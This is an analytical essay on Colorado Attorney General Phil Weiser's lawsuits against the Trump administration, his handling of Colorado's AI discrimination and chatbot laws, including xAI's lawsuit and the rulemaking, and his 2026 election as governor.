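One of the first suits, which succeeded, challenged the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) over its cancellation of $11 billion in public health grants. HHS cancelled them on 24 March 2025 with immediate effect. Congress had approved the money during the COVID-19 pandemic, and HHS told recipients that the grants were no longer necessary because the pandemic was over. But by then states were also using them for work such as tracking measles, running crisis hotlines and treating addiction. Colorado stood to lose $229 million, some of it for programmes that served more than 650 people with serious mental illness.

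Colorado, 22 other states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Rhode Island on 1 April. Two days later Judge Mary McElroy ordered HHS to stop the cancellations temporarily. McElroy wrote in her *Memorandum and Order* (2025) that the government's lawyer made no substantive argument at the hearing.

The next day, the Supreme Court gave the government a better argument when it allowed the administration to keep withholding money in a dispute over education grants. The Court reasoned that the claims were probably about contracts, and contract claims against the government generally belong in a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Colorado v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, HHS then asked McElroy to reconsider, arguing that she had no jurisdiction. The states added constitutional claims,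 arguing that HHS was taking over Congress's power over federal spending.

McElroy ruled for the states again on 16 May, with an injunction that required HHS to restore the money while the case continued. She gave particular weight to the fact that Congress had reviewed its pandemic spending in June 2023, after the pandemic officially ended, and cancelled $27 billion but kept the funds behind these grants. HHS could therefore hardly cite the end of the pandemic as a new reason to cancel them. The notices also cited grant conditions without identifying any that a state had broken. According to Healthcare Dive, McElroy, whom Trump appointed in 2019, wrote that agencies "do not have unfettered power to further a President's agenda".

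HHS appealed in July and withdrew the appeal two weeks later. The states have been able to use the money but do not have a final judgment. On 2 September 2026, both sides asked the court to pause the case until the Supreme Court decides whether to hear another case that could affect it, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Termination of Public Health Grants*.

### *Colorado v. Trump*

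Most of the suits concern policies that affect many states, but in *Colorado v. Trump* Weiser alleges that the administration singled out Colorado. He first sued over the decision to move the headquarters of US Space Command from Colorado Springs to Alabama, which he said was punishment for the state's system of voting by mail. He later expanded the suit to cover disputes over disaster relief, transport grants and food assistance. A federal judge has blocked the administration's threat to remove Coloradans from the food programme.

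Weiser's evidence improved in August 2026, when the state disclosed a White House email asking federal agencies to list "immediate actions" they could take "with respect to Colorado" (Bordelon, 2026, *State lawsuit alleges White House orchestrated campaign against Colorado*). The request does not include a motive, but Trump had threatened "harsh measures" unless Colorado released Tina Peters, a former county clerk in prison for crimes connected with a breach of election security.

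In *Taking a Stand*, Weiser (2026) calls the email a "smoking gun". The administration has asked the Tenth Circuit to stop Colorado from obtaining documents or testimony from the president's executive office, and Weiser's lawyers filed their reply on 3 December. If the administration wins, the state will find it much harder to prove who ordered what, and why.

### Whether the suits are partisan

Weiser announced his candidacy for governor on 2 January 2025, 18 days before Trump's inauguration, so he was a candidate when he brought nearly all of these suits. Axios' *Colorado AG hits Trump with 50th lawsuit* (2026) reported that they were raising his profile in the race. Axios' *How Colorado's AG is fighting Trump in court* (2025) described Colorado as part of a "blue-state resistance" that spends taxpayers' money. The objection to the suits is that a Democrat was using public office to fight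 a Republican president and advance his own career.

Weiser gave his fullest answer in *Attorney General Phil Weiser remarks at Lowry United Neighborhoods Town Hall* (Weiser, 2025). He said that whoever is president, he asks whether somebody is breaking the law and whether that harms Coloradans. He argued that he had applied the same standard during Trump's first term and had sued far less often then because the administration had broken the law less often.

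The comparison helps him, but it involves two terms of the same Republican president. His record under Joe Biden is a better test. Weiser did sue that administration in 2023, when Colorado joined a case against the Food and Drug Administration over its restrictions on the abortion pill mifepristone, but most Democrats support that cause. Republican attorneys general behave in much the same way. Texas alone sued the Biden administration more than 100 times. Party clearly affects which cases attorneys general bring, but we can't judge the merit of the cases from it. Judges have so far agreed with Weiser much more often than not.

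He also defended the cost of the suits. He had asked for about $600,000 to hire three lawyers and said the suits had protected more than $1 billion for Colorado, a return of at least 1,000 to 1. That ratio overstates the return because it leaves out the time of his existing staff, who did much of the work, and the spending of other states, since more than 20 often shared the cost. He acknowledged in a footnote that some of the money is protected only while a preliminary order lasts.

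Even a much lower return would justify the expense, provided Colorado needed to take part. It did in the health grants case, because McElroy's first order protected only the states that had sued. Weiser cited a KFF Health News analysis that found those states got most of their grants back, while states that stayed out lost heavily. Avoiding the case to look less partisan would have put $229 million at risk.

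## Colorado's AI law and the election as governor, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, a year before Colorado had a general law on AI regulation, Weiser led 22 other attorneys general from both parties in a letter to the NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency. According to Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser urges federal agency to prioritize transparent, risk-based approach* (2023), they wanted transparency, reliable testing and government enforcement, with the closest oversight for AI used in decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. They also called for high-risk systems to undergo outside audits and impact assessments (documented reviews of the harms an AI system may cause). Two years later, Weiser objected to a Colorado law that required these assessments from businesses using AI.

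### The 2024 law

That law was SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. It addressed discrimination by AI systems in consequential decisions, such as those about a person's access to a job, housing, credit, insurance, education or health care. It required both developers, who build the systems, and deployers, who use them, such as a landlord screening tenants, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. An employer using such a system would also have needed a risk management programme, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026).

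Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. Polis had published his reservations when he signed it, and on 13 June 2024 he, Weiser and the sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, promised in an open letter to revise it. Officials who must enforce a law rarely call for changes within weeks of its signing. Weiser said changes were needed because legislators had passed the Act in a hurry at the end of their session, without the long consultation behind the state's privacy law.

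Rodriguez proposed amendments the next year, but Weiser told a Senate committee on 5 May 2025 that they did not go far enough. His written statement, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser 2025), said that Congress should lead on AI and called state legislation a "second best strategy". He suggested that, as a first step, deployers might only have to disclose that they used AI in consequential decisions, and that any impact assessments should come from developers. He wanted an exemption for small companies, including start-ups no more than five years old that had raised up to $10 million and had up to $5 million in revenue. He said legislators should delay the law for a year if they could not fix it before the session ended.

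Weiser had a practical reason to focus on developers. Almost any organisation that buys software can be a deployer, and he said policing deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department. But a developer can't foresee everything its customers will do. For example, screening software may treat groups equally in the developer's tests but still produce discriminatory results when a landlord chooses an unusual cut-off score. Weiser proposed that developers assess the uses they expect, which would leave cases like the landlord's to ordinary discrimination law.

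He was fairly comfortable relying on ordinary law. In a speech that September, *Towards Effective AI Governance* (Colorado Attorney General 2025), he argued that regulation should address a harm, whatever technology causes it. His example was Citigroup, which federal regulators penalised for discriminating against Armenian American credit applicants based on their surnames. A law about AI would not have covered the bank's tools, which did not use AI, but it might burden an AI assistant that helps poor tenants fill in housing forms.

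The legislature made no changes in its regular session. Weiser repeated his warnings at an industry conference on 5 August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025). KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that other leading Democrats also pressed for changes, including Senator Michael Bennet, by then Weiser's opponent in the race for governor. In a special session later in August, legislators moved the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Weiser put off writing rules until the 2026 session was over, because legislators might make them obsolete within weeks.

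### Opposing a federal ban

A House committee had added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the federal budget bill. On 16 May, eleven days after his testimony, Weiser and 39 other attorneys general signed a letter opposing the ban, according to Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress not to prohibit* (2025). Weiser led the letter with the attorneys general of Vermont, Tennessee and New Hampshire, the last two of them Republicans. Polis publicly supported the ban, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). He did agree with Weiser that Colorado's own law needed changing. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

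Weiser reconciled his two positions in a later letter to congressional leaders, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE* (Weiser). His first choice was a federal law with enforceable standards that would override state law in most areas and that state attorneys general would help enforce. This is a version of the cooperative federalism he had studied as a professor, though it gives states less room to differ than he had defended in 1999. Until Congress passed such a law, he wanted states to remain free to act and to fix the laws they got wrong. The ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. He had also warned in his September speech that companies might use the ban to claim exemption from general laws whenever they used AI.

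The positions are consistent, because someone can dislike a law and still think the state should have the power to pass it. His request for delay is harder to reconcile with his statement to Congress that action was urgent. As evidence of urgency, he cited parents whose children had died by suicide or overdose after using social media and AI chatbots. The 2024 Act did little about such harms, however, so postponing it would not have left such children less protected. Applicants for jobs, loans and housing did lose protection, because they had to rely on older discrimination law for longer.

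In the same letter, he criticised a draft executive order that threatened to withhold federal money from Colorado because of the 2024 Act. He promised to sue if the administration adopted the order, though he was also asking the state to change the Act.

### xAI's lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court in Denver. Companies that challenge a state law usually sue the official who enforces it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* describes six constitutional claims. xAI argued that designing and training an AI model is expression protected by the First Amendment, and that Colorado was forcing it to promote the state's views. It also objected that the Act prohibited discrimination but exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

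In its complaint against the state, xAI (2026) quoted Weiser's August 2025 remark that the bill was "really problematic". This was embarrassing for Weiser, who had to defend the law, but a badly designed law can still be constitutional.

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It argued that deployers would have to adjust their systems by race and sex to remove differences in results, and that the Act therefore required unconstitutional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) calls this the Trump administration's first use of litigation to limit state regulation of AI. Weiser, who had sued that administration dozens of times, did not oppose its intervention. The same day, he joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend the case and enforcement of the Act.

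Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on 27 April. His order bars Weiser from enforcing the 2024 Act, or opening an investigation under it, until the court rules on a request from xAI for a preliminary injunction. The bar covers any violation up to 14 days after that ruling. xAI can make its request up to 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The order also applies to any law that replaced or amended the Act in the 2026 session.

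Weiser gave up little by pausing the law, because it was not yet in force, he wanted to change it, and he had written no rules for it. He conceded more by extending the pause to the law's replacement, because nobody had yet introduced that bill.

### The replacement

Legislators introduced SB 26-189, the ADMT (automated decision-making technology) Act, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Weiser had complained about how quickly the 2024 law passed, and this one took 13 days, although a working group that Polis convened had published the Act's main ideas in March. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies when automated decision-making technology processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision.

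A landlord that uses software to score applicants must give clear notice that it does so. If it turns an applicant down, it has 30 days to explain the decision in plain language and describe the part the software played. If the software relied on an eviction that belonged to someone else with the same name, the applicant can have the record corrected. The applicant can't demand a correction of the score itself, but can ask for a review by a trained person with authority to overturn the decision, where this is commercially reasonable.

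The new law is close to what Weiser had asked for. He had wanted to move impact assessments to developers, but Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) notes that the legislature dropped them altogether, along with risk management programmes and the duty of reasonable care. The definition of the covered technology does not depend on whether it counts as AI, which matches his argument about Citigroup. He did not get his exemption for small companies. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) notes that the duties apply to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. It is hard to know how much Weiser influenced the result, since Polis and the technology industry had pressed for many of the same changes and xAI's lawsuit added to the pressure.

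### Writing the rules

The Act required Weiser's office to write detailed rules before it took effect. On 11 August, the office published a draft that also covered the Chatbot Safety Act, which Polis had signed on 29 May and which also takes effect on 1 January. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the Chatbot Safety Act with 11 similar state laws.

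Companies that run chatbots must estimate users' ages, tell them they are talking to AI, and keep sexually explicit material and simulated emotional dependence away from minors. They also need a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. The legislature did not require rules for this law. Weiser's office decided to write some anyway, partly because the Act does not fully explain what companies must include in their annual reports to the office, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026).

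The law prohibits companies from presenting a chatbot's answers as equivalent to a licensed professional's services, but a user may want a chatbot to play a doctor in a story. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) explains that the draft rules use a standard based on what a reasonable user would believe.

For automated decisions, the central problem was defining when software "materially influences" a decision that a person formally makes. If a human signature were enough to avoid the law, a lender could pay someone to approve whatever the software recommended. The August draft offered two possible tests. Under both, the office would presume influence in certain circumstances, and the deployer could rebut the presumption by showing independent human judgment. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged that deployers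 would find the second test easier to satisfy. An interim draft on 6 October adopted that test.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed that choice but disliked the presumption. Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption applied whenever a reviewer had looked at the software's output and the decision was consistent with it. The Chamber is right that agreement proves little. If software rejects 30 of 100 applicants and a reviewer who ignores it also rejects 30, they will agree in about 58 cases by chance. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the deployer has the records.

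The Chamber also opposed a requirement to name each source of personal data, and said that disclosing scores could help people reverse-engineer a company's model. It wanted the duties to start at least 12 months after the final rules. The office had said only that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this statement would not bind anyone later. Technology and banking groups made similar complaints about timing at the public hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* (2026).

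By contrast, the privacy advocacy group EPIC and two other consumer groups argued that deployers could still use the rules to evade responsibility, though they called the rules a positive step (EPIC, 2026). EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams repeated the point at the hearing. EPIC had reason to worry, because the October draft had moved towards business on the central question of which decisions the law covers.

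### The race for governor

Weiser was running for governor throughout these disputes. He had entered the race in January 2025, three months before Bennet, who was much better known. Three of Colorado's four Democrats in the US House soon backed Bennet, as did Denver's mayor and the leaders of the state legislature. In June 2025, Bennet's campaign released a poll that showed him 31 points ahead.

Bennet's side also had more money. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that a super PAC supporting him spent about $11 million, including more than $5.1 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC supporting Weiser spent about $1.4 million. Weiser's campaign raised $6.8 million and Bennet's raised $5 million, but Bennet lent his campaign another $1 million near the end. Altogether,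 Bennet's side had about $17 million and Weiser's about $8 million.

The newspaper found few policy differences between Weiser and Bennet, though it considered Bennet more progressive on climate and health care. The candidates argued mostly about who had stood up to Trump. Weiser attacked Bennet for voting to confirm some of Trump's nominees, but also told voters that Bennet was too valuable in the Senate to lose. Bennet said in a debate that Weiser had been "completely missing in action" during Trump's first term, as Denver7's *Phil Weiser wins Democratic primary for Colorado governor* (2026) reports. Bennet's allies also criticised donations Weiser had accepted.

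The charge was exaggerated. Weiser took office halfway through that term and brought 11 suits in the two years that remained, though he stayed out of some cases that other Democratic attorneys general filed. At the 2025 town hall, he had said he brought fewer suits in that term because there were fewer violations of the law.

Weiser beat Senator Bennet in the primary on 30 June 2026. The Associated Press called the race that evening when Weiser was ahead by 10 percentage points, and with 77 per cent of the vote reported he had more than 54 per cent. The Colorado Sun attributes his win to his early start, his constant travel, voters' dislike of incumbents and their doubts about why Bennet wanted to leave the Senate. Before Bennet, the last sitting senator the paper could find who had lost a primary for governor was Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas in 2010.

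The general election was less competitive, since Republicans had not won a statewide race in Colorado since 2016. Weiser beat their nominee, Victor Marx, on 3 November. At his first news conference as governor-elect, he said some of the measures on the same ballot might need "adjustments", according to CBS News' *Colorado's Governor elect Phil Weiser says "adjustments" may be needed* (2026).

### Handing over enforcement

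Both AI laws take effect 11 days before Weiser becomes governor and Jena Griswold, the secretary of state, succeeds him as attorney general. He is very unlikely to bring a case under the ADMT Act in those 11 days. Before suing, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The order in the xAI case also bars enforcement for now.

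The deadline for xAI's request depends on when the office adopts final rules, and no adoption had been reported by early December. If the office adopted the rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January, the day of Weiser's inauguration. The court's docket showed no request by mid-November. EPIC thinks the new law may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, because it removed many of the provisions the company had challenged, but the order allows xAI to amend its complaint.

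Griswold will inherit the order along with the case. Because it bars enforcement over violations up to 14 days after the court's ruling, she could not later pursue a company for what it did in January unless the court changed the terms. It is less clear whether the order covers the Chatbot Safety Act, which legislators added to the same part of Colorado's consumer protection law but which did not replace the 2024 Act. Davis Polk writes that the ADMT Act's starting date depends on Weiser's office finishing the rules in time, while the office gives 1 January without that condition.

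As governor, Weiser will no longer enforce these laws but will be able to sign or veto changes to them. He will also oversee state agencies that might use AI. In his September 2025 speech, when he was already a candidate, he said AI could help with water management, wildfire risk and public safety.
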